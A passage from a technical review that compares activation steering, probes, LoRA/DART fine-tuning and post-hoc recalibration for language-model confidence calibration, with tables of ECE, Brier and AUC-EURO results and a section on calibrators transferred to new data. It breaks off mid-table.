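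The published scores still make a rough check possible. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of ECE, so an ideal calibrator would lower the uncorrected model's Brier score to at most

$$\mathrm{Brier}-\mathrm{ECE}^2$$

The same check works for ATS and ActCab. The third column of the table comes from this formula and the others from the papers.

| Method, model and test | Uncorrected Brier score | Upper limit after ideal recalibration | Brier score with the method |
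|---|---|---|---|
| ATS, Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.313 | 0.224 | 0.227 |
| ATS, Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.239 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| ActCab, Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.196 | 0.167 | 0.179 |
| ActCab, Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.218 | 0.199 | 0.177 |
| CORAL, Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.226 | 0.192 | 0.179 |
| CORAL, DeepSeek-7B, MMLU | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| CORAL, Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.183 |
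| CORAL, Mistral-7B, RACE | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.156 |

Ideal recalibration would match or beat ATS in eight of the nine combinations of model and test that Xie and colleagues report. But it would need labelled questions from each test, and ATS used none. ATS may therefore be useful where such labels are missing, even if the activations do little to improve discrimination. ActCab had training questions from each of its five question sets, and ideal recalibration would still beat it on three.

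A calibrator could have achieved at least 70% of CORAL's improvement in Brier score for Mistral on MMLU and nearly all of it for DeepSeek. On CommonsenseQA, an ideal calibrator would do clearly better than CORAL. On RACE, however, Mistral had little miscalibration to remove, and a calibrator that preserves the top answer could not have produced CORAL's 13.5-point gain in accuracy.

This check assumes that CORAL's published Brier scores measure only the confidence in the chosen answer. The paper's formula instead sums the squared errors over all options, but under that formula every wrong answer would score at least 0.5. At 54% accuracy, DeepSeek's average score on MMLU would then be at least 0.23, which is higher than the reported 0.213.

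The large gain on RACE may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the probe corrects for the wording of the options rather than reading a signal of correctness in the activations. If the base probabilities come from the full text of each option, long or unusual wording can lower an option's probability even when it is correct. A probe can learn to correct for this, but a formula that uses only option length might do so too. A baseline with the original probabilities and option lengths as inputs would help separate the two explanations.

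### CORAL on four other benchmarks

Miao and colleagues also applied the probe trained on RACE and CommonsenseQA to four other multiple-choice tests without retraining it. ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA cover school science, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and Math-MC contains mathematics problems.

| Test | Measure | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
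| ARC-Challenge | Accuracy | 61.9% → 73.5% | 64.3% → 74.4% | 54.2% → 63.8% |
| | ECE | 0.086 → 0.037 | 0.048 → 0.041 | 0.062 → 0.055 |
| HellaSwag | Accuracy | 81.2% → 82.4% | 77.6% → 81.4% | 76.4% → 82.0% |
| | ECE | 0.329 → 0.031 | 0.285 → 0.104 | 0.295 → 0.114 |
| OpenBookQA | Accuracy | 50.4% → 63.2% | 49.8% → 65.4% | 48.0% → 62.8% |
| | ECE | 0.114 → 0.107 | 0.176 → 0.072 | 0.171 → 0.115 |
| Math-MC | Accuracy | 44.9% → 45.7% | 56.8% → 58.0% | 40.0% → 43.7% |
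| | ECE | 0.202 → 0.032 | 0.051 → 0.032 | 0.131 → 0.065 |

Both measures improved in all twelve cases, which is good evidence that the probe learned something that applies beyond its training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 percentage points, or 14% in relative terms. The gains were large on the two science tests but small on Math-MC. Mistral's gain on Math-MC looks much larger on one of the ICML slides, which gives a baseline accuracy of 27.4%, but the few-shot baseline in the preprint is 44.9%.

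The probe stayed fixed, but according to the paper's appendix, CORAL's layer and strength were chosen separately for each model and dataset. If those datasets included the four new tests, CORAL used some labelled questions from them, and a fair comparison would fit a calibrator on the same questions.

On HellaSwag, for example, Mistral's accuracy is 81%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.19 to its ECE. Its original ECE of 0.329 must therefore include a good deal of underconfidence, much of which a temperature below 1 could correct. By the same check as above, an ideal calibrator fitted on HellaSwag would give Mistral a Brier score of 0.135 or less, compared with 0.146 for CORAL.

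### Editing the activations instead

Of the methods that Miao and colleagues compare with CORAL, only Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), from 2023, changes the activations. ITI trains a probe on each attention head to distinguish true from false answers and selects the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 by default. It then shifts the output of each selected head by a difference-in-means vector that points from false answers to true ones. Miao and colleagues tuned the strength of this shift using ECE on validation questions.

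The published results for ITI are poor. On MMLU, it lowered Mistral's ECE only from 0.185 to 0.177 and reduced accuracy from 61.3% to 59.0%. But the figures are so regular that they are hard to trust, as the Math-MC results show. The ratios in the table are calculated from the published values.

| Model | Accuracy, few-shot | Accuracy, ITI | Ratio | ECE, few-shot | ECE, ITI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
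| Mistral-7B | 44.89% | 27.55% | 0.614 | 0.2016 | 0.7594 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.78% | 34.85% | 0.614 | 0.0512 | 0.1929 | 3.77 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 39.95% | 24.52% | 0.614 | 0.1311 | 0.4939 | 3.77 |

Three separate experiments would almost never give the same ratios to three digits. On MMLU, too, ITI's accuracy is 96.2% of the few-shot accuracy for all three models. CORAL's results don't have this pattern. A scaling step or a data-processing error could explain it. Whatever the cause, the ITI figures can't count as independent measurements on three models, so they are weak evidence that editing activations works worse than adjusting probabilities.

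In a more useful test of steering from the same paper, Miao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, and looked for features that affected calibration or accuracy. Steering with the 128 most helpful features lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and raised ECE by 0.14 points. CorrSteer, a published method of this kind, lowered DeepSeek's ECE on MMLU only from 0.221 to 0.220, while CORAL lowered it to 0.062.

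The information about correctness seems to be spread across many attention heads. When Miao and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of DeepSeek's 960 heads, the best one explained only 8.5% of the variance in the residuals. The top 48 heads accounted for 16% of the total predictive signal, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. This would limit methods that edit a few heads or features. It matters less for steering vectors that change all the coordinates of a layer, which Miao and colleagues did not test.

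### Activations against recalibrated confidence

In their ACUTE protocol, Subramani and colleagues train classifiers on a model's activations to predict whether its output is correct. They compare these classifiers with the raw token-probability confidence and with two versions of it recalibrated without activations, a comparison that is missing for CORAL. One version is recalibrated with a histogram and the other with kernel regression, which replaces the histogram's bins with a smooth average.

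The tests cover MMLU, tool-calling (writing a correct call to a piece of software) and summaries of scientific papers. The table gives averages over six models. AUC-EURO measures how useful the confidence is for deciding which outputs to trust, and higher is better.

| Source of confidence | MMLU: smECE | MMLU: AUC-EURO | Tool-calling: smECE | Tool-calling: AUC-EURO | Summaries: smECE | Summaries: AUC-EURO |
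|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Histogram recalibration | 0.11 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Kernel regression | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, late layers | 0.07 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

On MMLU, kernel regression alone raised AUC-EURO by 0.07, and using activations raised it by another 0.04. Since smECE was the same with and without activations, the additional gain probably came from better discrimination. This gain was largest where trusting a wrong answer is harmful. For the highest third of confidence thresholds, AUC-EURO rose from 0.74 to 0.80, but for the lowest third it rose only from 0.90 to 0.91.

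The activations helped most in tool-calling. ACUTE had a higher calibration error (smECE) there than either recalibrated baseline, but its AUC-EURO was 0.09 higher, so it must have been better at separating correct calls from incorrect ones. Fitting a calibrator to ACUTE's own output might improve it further. The activations still helped when each layer was reduced to one number, its similarity to the final layer, which gave an AUC-EURO of 0.83. On the summaries, recalibrating the raw confidence worked as well as reading the activations.

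## The experiment that stacks steering and recalibration

Nikas and colleagues steered seven language models, fitted calibrators to the steered models' confidence, and compared the results with those from the same calibrators on the unsteered models. This appears to be the only published study that tests steering and recalibration together. With token-probability confidence, the benefit of steering remained after recalibration in one of the seven models. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning, which they also tested, remained in all seven.

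### Vectors for ambiguity

The study is based on the idea that a model may answer confidently under one reading of a question and overlook another. In "Where is the bank?", "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river, and a model that can't tell which should be less sure of its answer. Nikas and colleagues built a separate steering vector for each of four kinds of ambiguity, using AMBIENT, a dataset that pairs ambiguous sentences with rewrites that settle the meaning.

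| Kind | Training pairs | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | 497 | "I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car." | the speaker is worried, or is breaking bad news |
| Lexical | 244 | "John and Anna are married." | to each other, or to other people |
| Scopal | 90 | "The novel has not been banned in many schools." | many schools allow it, or few have banned it |
| Syntactic | 76 | "There will be more interesting seminars..." | a larger number, or better ones |

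They put each sentence into a prompt that asks whether it is ambiguous, recorded the activation one token after the final "Answer:", and took the difference between the mean activations for ambiguous sentences and for their rewrites.

To choose the layer, they measured how far steering moves the model's judgement of a sentence $s$:

$$\psi(s)=\log P(\text{Yes}\mid s)-\log P(\text{No}\mid s),\qquad \Delta(s)=\psi_{+\alpha}(s)-\psi_{-\alpha}(s)$$

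Here $\psi$ is the log-odds that the model calls the sentence ambiguous, and $\Delta$ is the difference in $\psi$ between steering towards ambiguity and steering away from it. The selectivity of a layer is the average $\Delta$ on ambiguous sentences minus the average on their clear rewrites. If the average $\Delta$ were 1.5 on ambiguous sentences and 1.0 on clear ones, selectivity would be 0.5. The researchers averaged selectivity over eleven steering strengths and the four kinds of ambiguity, and kept the layer with the highest value. In every model, that layer was in the early to middle part.

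This is a sensible way to look for a vector that improves discrimination, because it favors layers where the effect depends on the input. But the researchers describe the effect as weak. It also depends on whether a sentence is ambiguous, and the procedure doesn't compare right answers with wrong ones.

In one example, an unsteered model was asked when the current Dalai Lama was born and correctly chose 1935, with a confidence of 5 out of 5. When steered towards ambiguity, it again chose 1935 but lowered its confidence to 4, partly because it had invented a fifteenth Dalai Lama, born in 1965, whom the fourteenth had supposedly selected in 2011. The question has one reading and the answer was right, so the drop in confidence was a mistake.

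### Steering, LoRA and DART

The experiment compares four versions of each model: the original, a steered one and two fine-tuned ones. The steered version adds a vector at the chosen layer, from the token that ends the user's turn to the last token of the prompt. The researchers tried four separate vectors and their average.

The first fine-tuned version uses LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The other uses DART (Direction-Aligned Regularization for Tuning), which Nikas and colleagues introduce. DART also trains with LoRA, but it discourages changes to the activations that point away from the ambiguity directions. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer of question $i$, the loss is

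$$\mathcal L_i=(1-p_i)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE},i}+p_i\,\bigl\lVert (I-P)(h_i-h_{0,i})\bigr\rVert^2$$

The first term contains the ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, $h_{0,i}$ is the activation of the original model at the selected layer and $h_i$ is the activation of the model being trained. The matrix $P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the ambiguity directions, so $(I-P)$ keeps only the part of the change in activation that lies outside that space, and the second term penalizes only that part.

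The weights matter as much as the directions. When the model already gives the correct answer 90% probability, the cross-entropy on that question gets a tenth of its usual weight. Plain LoRA keeps rewarding the model for pushing 90% towards 100%, which encourages overconfidence, and DART largely removes that reward. This weighting could improve calibration with any set of directions, so the researchers also ran DART with random directions in place of the ambiguity vectors. The penalty applies at only one layer, so it doesn't restrict how later layers use the activations.

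The experiment includes each of the four versions without a calibrator and with each of four calibrators (temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression), which makes 20 variants for every combination of model, dataset and kind of confidence. The models, all tuned as assistants, are Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma 4 E4B, OLMo-3-7B and Phi-4-mini.

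### Which data served which purpose

The researchers used the 684 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions that have at least four answer options, and cut longer lists of options to four. AmbigQA, unlike MMLU and TruthfulQA, asks for free-form answers to questions that may have several readings, so an ambiguity vector is most likely to help there.

| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Choice of settings and fitting of calibrators | Evaluation |
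|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,000 auxiliary training questions | validation questions | test questions |
| TruthfulQA | none (the models fine-tuned on MMLU) | nine tenths of the questions | the remaining tenth, in rotation, with 20 repetitions |
| AmbigQA | 5,000 training questions | validation questions | 5,036 other questions from the training split |

The evaluation questions were not used in any earlier choice. However, the search covered up to 55 settings for steering (five vectors at eleven strengths) and only six each for LoRA and DART, which gave steering more chances to find a good one. But LoRA and DART were trained on thousands of questions with known answers, while the steering vectors came only from pairs of sentences.

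The researchers tested for significance with paired permutation tests. Suppose steering raises AUC-EURO, which measures how useful confidence is for deciding which answers to trust, by 0.01. Each shuffle in the test swaps the steered and unsteered results on a random set of questions and recalculates the difference. If steering had no effect, the swaps wouldn't matter, so the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed 0.01. They used 5,000 shuffles for MMLU and AmbigQA and 1,000 for TruthfulQA, where each shuffle also repeated the choice of settings.

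A correction for multiple testing covers nine tests at a time, from three measures (smECE, AUC-EURO and AUROC) on three datasets. It applies separately to each combination of model, method and kind of confidence, so it doesn't adjust for the added chance of a significant result from testing seven models.

### Before recalibration

The methods differ widely in the published results for Llama-3.3-70B on AmbigQA. Confidence here comes from the token probabilities of the generated answer, adjusted for its length. The F1 score measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a correct answer.

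| Version | smECE | AUC-EURO | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 | 0.540 | 0.554 |
| Steering | 0.458 | 0.599 | 0.504 |
| LoRA | 0.127 | 0.777 | 0.628 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 | 0.774 | 0.614 |
| DART | 0.090 | 0.778 | 0.596 |

Steering removed about a sixth of the calibration error, while DART removed five sixths. Steering also made the answers worse, lowering F1 by 0.05, whereas all three kinds of fine-tuning improved them.

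The original model's exact answers were right 43% of the time. If it was overconfident throughout, its calibration error of 0.543 means its average confidence was about 97%. When accuracy is near 50%, a constant confidence equal to the accuracy has an AUC-EURO of about 0.75. A calibrator that ignored the original model's confidence and always output 43% would therefore have raised its AUC-EURO from 0.540 to roughly 0.75, far above the steered model's 0.599.

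The fine-tuned models look less impressive by the same standard. Nearly nine tenths of DART's gain in AUC-EURO lies below 0.75, a score that constant confidence could reach. Only the remaining gain, about 0.03, might reflect better discrimination.

DART's smECE was 0.037 lower than LoRA's, but its AUC-EURO was only 0.001 higher. AUC-EURO rises with better calibration as well as better discrimination, so it would probably have risen more if DART had kept LoRA's discrimination and improved only the calibration. On this dataset, the ambiguity directions seem to have corrected mostly the kind of error that a calibrator also corrects.

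The original Llama-3.3-70B was again overconfident on MMLU and TruthfulQA. Steering changed this only slightly. LoRA reduced the calibration error and DART reduced it further, with little effect on accuracy. Nikas and colleagues report broadly the same ranking of these methods across their models.

Stated confidence was much worse calibrated than token-probability confidence, and the methods generally improved it less. For Llama-3.3-70B, steering barely changed it on either multiple-choice test. The scoring accounts for part of the difficulty, because the researchers counted any reply that lacked either a readable answer or a readable rating as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Such replies were especially common with Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA after fine-tuning, and no calibrator that preserves order can move them below the genuine ratings. Results for stated confidence therefore partly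 measure whether a method disturbs the format of the reply.

### Random vectors of the same kind

Nikas and colleagues compared the ambiguity vectors with 20 random directions in Llama-3.3-70B. The ambiguity vectors beat most of the random ones in some settings, but not consistently across datasets and kinds of confidence. Steering generally had very little effect on calibration in this test. A sentiment vector, built from positive and negative texts and used at its best strength, also had little effect.

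The control is particularly useful because the selected strengths were high. For token-probability confidence, the selected strength was 200% of the average activation length on all three datasets, the highest value available in the search. After normalisation, adding a nearly perpendicular vector of that length shrinks the activation's original content to about 45% of its usual size, whatever the vector represents.

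The model can still answer questions, probably because the vector is added only to the last few tokens of the prompt. The question's activations are unchanged, and later layers can still use them through attention. But some of the change in confidence at this strength may come from disturbing those last tokens. We can conclude that a vector has an effect beyond this disturbance only if it reliably beats random vectors.

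The choice of vector also gives little support to the idea that ambiguity is what matters. The search picked the scopal vector for MMLU, the lexical one for TruthfulQA and the syntactic one for AmbigQA. There is no obvious reason why MMLU questions should depend on the scope of words like "many". If several vectors perform about equally well, chance largely determines which one scores highest on the validation questions.

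The choice of directions mattered more for DART. Random directions also improved on the original model, as expected from the weighting of the loss, but the ambiguity directions gave a lower smECE and a higher AUC-EURO than random ones on all three datasets for both kinds of confidence. On AmbigQA, the difference in AUC-EURO was 0.004.

### After recalibration

All four calibrators greatly reduced the original model's calibration error. Combining one with steering or fine-tuning therefore helps only if the steered or fine-tuned model still does better than the original when both use the same calibrator.

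Steering with token-probability confidence kept its gain in AUC-EURO after recalibration only in Llama-3.3-70B. In the other six models, calibrating the unsteered outputs made steering redundant. The gains from LoRA and DART mostly remained in all seven models.

One success in seven is weak evidence that steering adds something even in the largest model. Suppose that steering never helps after recalibration, and that the tests for each model have a 5% chance of producing at least one false positive. If the models were independent, the chance of seeing a significant result in one or more of the seven would be

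$$1-0.95^7\approx0.30$$

The real chance could be lower, since only a positive difference in AUC-EURO would count as a surviving gain, or higher, since there are four calibrators to try. The result could also be real, because a larger model may have a clearer representation of ambiguity. Repeating the experiment on other models of that size would show whether chance or model size explains the result. The result for Qwen3.5-27B, the next largest model in the study, doesn't support the model-size explanation.

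Choosing the steering vector and strength by raw AUC-EURO may have put steering at a disadvantage, because this method favours settings that only lower confidence, which a calibrator also does.

The researchers chose the settings for LoRA and DART in the same way, so both had the same disadvantage, but their gains remained after recalibration. The most likely reason is that both methods use thousands of questions with known answers for training, which can teach a network which of its answers tend to be wrong and also help it answer more questions correctly. On AmbigQA, LoRA raised F1 from 0.554 to 0.628. AUC-EURO depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so a gain that remains after recalibration could come from more accurate answers rather than a better confidence score. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, accuracy changed little, so better discrimination is the more likely explanation.

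The published significance tests after recalibration compare each method only with the original model, so they don't show whether DART still beats LoRA. The two were already close in AUC-EURO on AmbigQA before recalibration, so DART's advantage there may well be too small to detect after both are recalibrated.

### "Complementary" and "not consistently additive"

Nikas and colleagues describe output recalibration as complementary to steering and DART, but also write that the gains are "not consistently additive". Both statements are true, but they are about different questions.

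Steering and recalibration are "complementary" here in the sense that fitting a calibrator to a steered model improves its calibration further. This is weak evidence for steering, because the steered Llama still had a calibration error of 0.458 on AmbigQA, which almost any calibrator would reduce. A calibrator would also improve the calibration of a model steered with a random vector.

In six of the seven models, adding steering to a calibrator brought no lasting gain. This is a stronger result than "not consistently additive", which could mean only that the combined gain is smaller than the sum of the separate gains. A smaller combined gain would be unsurprising, because both methods correct the same overconfidence. Someone who already has labelled questions and a calibrator would have no reason to steer those six models with these vectors. Combining a calibrator with LoRA or DART is often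 better than recalibration alone, and the main text of the paper accordingly recommends combining calibrators with these two methods but does not include steering in that recommendation.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment tested only one concept, ambiguity, which was not the most obvious choice. Most errors on MMLU probably come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which an ambiguity vector does not address. The researchers acknowledge this, but they chose ambiguity because the same sentences can be used with any model, whereas what a model doesn't know differs from one model to the next. They leave open whether vectors for uncertainty or difficulty would work better.

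They also added the vector at the same strength on every question, whether or not the answer was likely to be right. For token-probability confidence, the highest strength tried was always the best, so even stronger steering might have scored better before recalibration. That possible gain would be a poor reason to try stronger steering, because the vector was already twice as long as the activation.

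The negative result applies to a fixed vector not trained to predict correctness. It is good evidence that such a vector can improve calibration on its own but add nothing when combined with a calibrator, as the mathematics allows. It is much weaker evidence about methods that use correctness labels to decide when and how to steer. LoRA and DART use such labels, and their gains remained after recalibration, which suggests that steering methods that use labels are worth testing in the same way.

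### Studies that come close

A few other studies combine recalibration with a change to the model, but not in the way this test requires. Miao and Ungar calibrate the target before they steer towards it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) applies temperature scaling to the classifier that decides how strongly to steer. The classifier's ECE was between 0.025 and 0.049 before scaling, and scaling changed it by at most about 0.01. This shows that the classifier was reliable, but the paper does not examine the steered model's confidence.

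*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) is closer to the LoRA and DART arms. It trains a model with calibration-aware reinforcement learning, then applies Platt scaling or isotonic regression. The combination tended to have the lowest ECE. But ECE after recalibration can't show whether the training added information, and the differences may only reflect how well the calibrator fitted.

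In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) compare an intervention on activations with temperature scaling on multiple-choice questions. Their method, CoCHI, sorts a set of answers, typically fewer than 50, by whether they are right and whether the model's confidence is at least 0.5. It then learns which attention heads support each group of answers. On every question, it switches off the six to eight highest-scoring heads among those that support confident errors and those that don't support confident right answers.

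On MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, temperature scaling gave an ECE of 0.057 and a Brier score of 0.194, and CoCHI gave 0.049 and 0.174. For this model and Gemma-2-9B, CoCHI had the lower Brier score on all four benchmarks in the main comparison, by 0.001 to 0.019. Some of that difference could be better discrimination, which would survive recalibration, and some could be miscalibration that the single temperature didn't correct. With Gemma on a test of medical exam questions, ECE was still 0.178 after temperature scaling and 0.172 with CoCHI, so substantial miscalibration remained in both cases for a better calibrator to correct. Fitting the same calibrator to the original model and to the one with the heads switched off would separate the two explanations, but the main comparison doesn't include that step.

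Their random control is also inconclusive. Switching off randomly chosen heads lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU to 21%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Switching off eight of the model's 1,024 heads at random would be very unlikely to lower accuracy that much, so the control was probably matched in number to a much larger set of heads than the six to eight that CoCHI removes.

The best candidate for a gain that survives is the probe-controlled method of Li and colleagues, which uses correctness labels in the way that the ambiguity vectors do not. A probe estimates the chance $s$ that a confident answer is wrong. If the estimate is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise the method multiplies the output of each selected attention head by

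$$1+(g-1)s$$

where $g$ is a learned factor for that head. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B had answered "yes" to the question of whether it was confident 97.5% of the time. The intervention at the last token before that reply changed 82% of the unjustified yeses to "no", along with 11% of the justified ones. Applied to the five preceding tokens instead, it lowered ECE from 0.219 to 0.092 and raised AUROC from 0.665 to 0.911.

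Adding an ordinary difference-in-means vector at the same last token did not help, with an ECE of 0.219 and an AUROC of 0.667. The comparison may be unfair, because the vector's length was limited to between 1 and 8 units regardless of the activations' length, and it changed only 0.1% of the unjustified yes answers. A longer vector might at least have lowered confidence.

Li and colleagues did not fit a calibrator after steering, but the gain in AUROC should survive one, because a calibrator that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, such a calibrator could not produce the gain in the unsteered model. The steered model's confidence still needs to be compared with the probe's own estimate, which already separates right from wrong answers among the confident ones. After recalibration, that estimate might serve just as well as a confidence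 score, without any change to the attention heads.

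## What happens when the questions change: tests on new data

Nikas and colleagues fitted their calibrators on questions from the same datasets as their test questions. Calibrators are dependable in that case. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) reports that confidence calibrated on validation data stayed calibrated on test data from the same distribution. But users of a deployed system may ask quite different questions, and steering and recalibration both depend on the questions used to set them up.

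A calibrator learns how often answers with a given score $c$ are right in its fitting set. It stays calibrated on new data only if

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{right}\mid c)=P_{\text{fit}}(\text{right}\mid c)$$

A calibrator stays accurate on new questions if each score goes with the same accuracy as in the fitting set, even if high scores become more or less common. Suppose 75% of the answers scored at 0.9 in the fitting set were right, so the calibrator turns 0.9 into 0.75. If only half of such answers are right on harder questions, the calibrated confidence is 25 percentage points too high.

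Steering can fail in more ways. The vector comes from one set of texts, its strength suits the average question in the tuning set, and its effect depends on the activations it is added to. When steering fails, the calibrator fitted after it no longer makes the right correction. In the earlier example, steering A lowered confidence from 0.9 to the correct 0.6, so a temperature fitted afterwards would be 1. If the vector has no effect on a new kind of question that the model answers with the same accuracy, confidence stays at 0.9, the calibrator doesn't change it, and the model is again overconfident by the full 30 points.

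### Calibrators on new secret words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests how well the confidence of four oracles predicts whether their answers are right. The inspected model has learned to give hints about a secret word without ever naming it, and the oracle has to name the word. The test used 20 words with 300 prompt combinations each, for a total of 6,000 samples per oracle and score.

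The oracle receives the other model's activations through a form of steering. At ten positions, the software rescales an activation $h$ from the inspected model to the length of the oracle's own activation $r$ and adds it:

$$r'=r+\lVert r\rVert\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The calibrators therefore work on the outputs of a steered model. But the steering supplies the oracle's input instead of correcting its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering and recalibration complement each other.

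Torrielli and colleagues fitted four calibrators using two different splits of the data. In the random split, they fitted on half of the samples and tested on the other half, with all 20 words in both halves. In the split by word, they fitted on ten words and tested on the other ten. The table gives ECE for three scores. "Forced choice" is the oracle's probability for its top word among the 20 candidates, and "token probability" and "stated number" refer to a free-text answer.

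| Oracle and score | Random split: none | Temperature | Platt | New words: none | Temperature | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, forced choice | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-8B, token probability | 0.258 | 0.157 | 0.018 | 0.172 | 0.180 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-8B, stated number | 0.579 | 0.241 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.354 | 0.219 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, forced choice | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.036 |
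| Qwen3.6-27B, token probability | 0.138 | 0.096 | 0.030 | 0.142 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, stated number | 0.744 | 0.403 | 0.017 | 0.740 | 0.399 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-2-9B, forced choice | 0.092 | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.072 | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B, token probability | 0.046 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-2-9B, stated number | 0.789 | 0.455 | 0.013 | 0.852 | 0.518 | 0.139 |
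| Gemma-3-27B, forced choice | 0.133 | 0.093 | 0.012 | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-3-27B, token probability | 0.152 | 0.146 | 0.021 | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.040 |
| Gemma-3-27B, stated number | 0.566 | 0.230 | 0.009 | 0.512 | 0.176 | 0.110 |

Isotonic regression and beta calibration came within 0.013 of Platt scaling in every row. According to the paper's text, all four calibrators brought almost every ECE close to zero on the random split, but temperature scaling left the stated number with an ECE of 0.23 to 0.46. Part of the reason is that temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence past 0.5. The search for the temperature also seems to have stopped early, because adding accuracy to the remaining error gives a confidence of about 0.66 on all four oracles. With no limit on the temperature, the confidence would have fallen to 0.5, leaving an error of 0.07 to 0.29.

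Platt scaling gave a near-perfect result on the stated number, even though that number was little or no better than chance at separating correct answers from incorrect ones (AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53). Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" on essentially every sample. When the score is almost constant, a calibrator can only learn the overall accuracy of its fitting set and assign it to every answer.

The split by word shows this. The published values imply that Gemma-3-27B named about 38% of the fitting words and 49% of the test words correctly. Its ECE after Platt scaling was 0.110. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from about 52% to 30%, and its ECE after scaling was 0.219. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy barely changed, from about 22% to 25%, so the change could add little calibration error.

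Qwen3.6-27B's good results on new words may be luck. Torrielli and colleagues divided the words only once, and words vary widely in difficulty, so another division could easily favour a different oracle. Qwen3-8B answered each question 20 times, and its most frequent answer was right on 83% of the samples for "moon" but only 12% for "rock".

Scores that discriminate well mostly lost less calibration on new words. Forced choice had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on every oracle, and its ECE on new words after Platt scaling was 0.04 or less on three of the four and 0.097 on the other, Gemma-2-9B. A good score tends to be lower on a harder word, so calibration depends less on the average difficulty staying the same. If steering improved discrimination, it might also make a calibrator applied afterwards more robust, but nobody seems to have tested this.

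A calibrator fitted on old data can also make calibration worse on new data. On new words, Platt scaling raised the ECE of Gemma-2-9B's token probability from 0.072 to 0.101.

### Calibrators on harder questions and other models

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, moved calibrators between two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder GSMHard, and between two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. They report the change in ECE, which the table adds to the uncorrected ECE to show how much error remained.

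| Calibrator fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
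| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

For comparison, isotonic regression fitted on matching data gave Llama an ECE of 0.056 on GSM8K and 0.064 on GSMHard.

Ma and colleagues emphasise that a calibrator trained on the easy set helps on the hard one, but usually not the other way round. The errors that remain after transfer are more alike. With isotonic regression, Llama's calibration error was 0.413 going from GSM8K to GSMHard and 0.355 going from GSMHard to GSM8K. Its accuracy was 82% on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard, so a calibrator that has learned one of these levels will be far off at the other. The transfer from easy to hard counts as an improvement mainly because the uncorrected model was even worse.

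Transferring Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K failed in a different way. The resulting ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, so Llama's confidence must have dropped almost to zero. Qwen needed a temperature of 3.9 because its raw probabilities were so close to 1, while Llama needed only 1.8. The temperature was presumably applied to the whole vocabulary, where flattening the probabilities can push the top one far below 0.5. Qwen's GSMHard temperature seems to have had much the same effect on Llama on that dataset, but the result looks like a success because near-zero confidence is closer to an accuracy of 35% than the original confidence was.

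*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* compares temperatures fitted on matching and non-matching data, evaluating both on a mixture of four multiple-choice tests that includes MMLU and medical exam questions. In the non-matching condition, the methods that require training were trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, and the temperature was presumably fitted on it too.

| Model | ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from other data | Temperature from matching data |
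|---|---|---|---|
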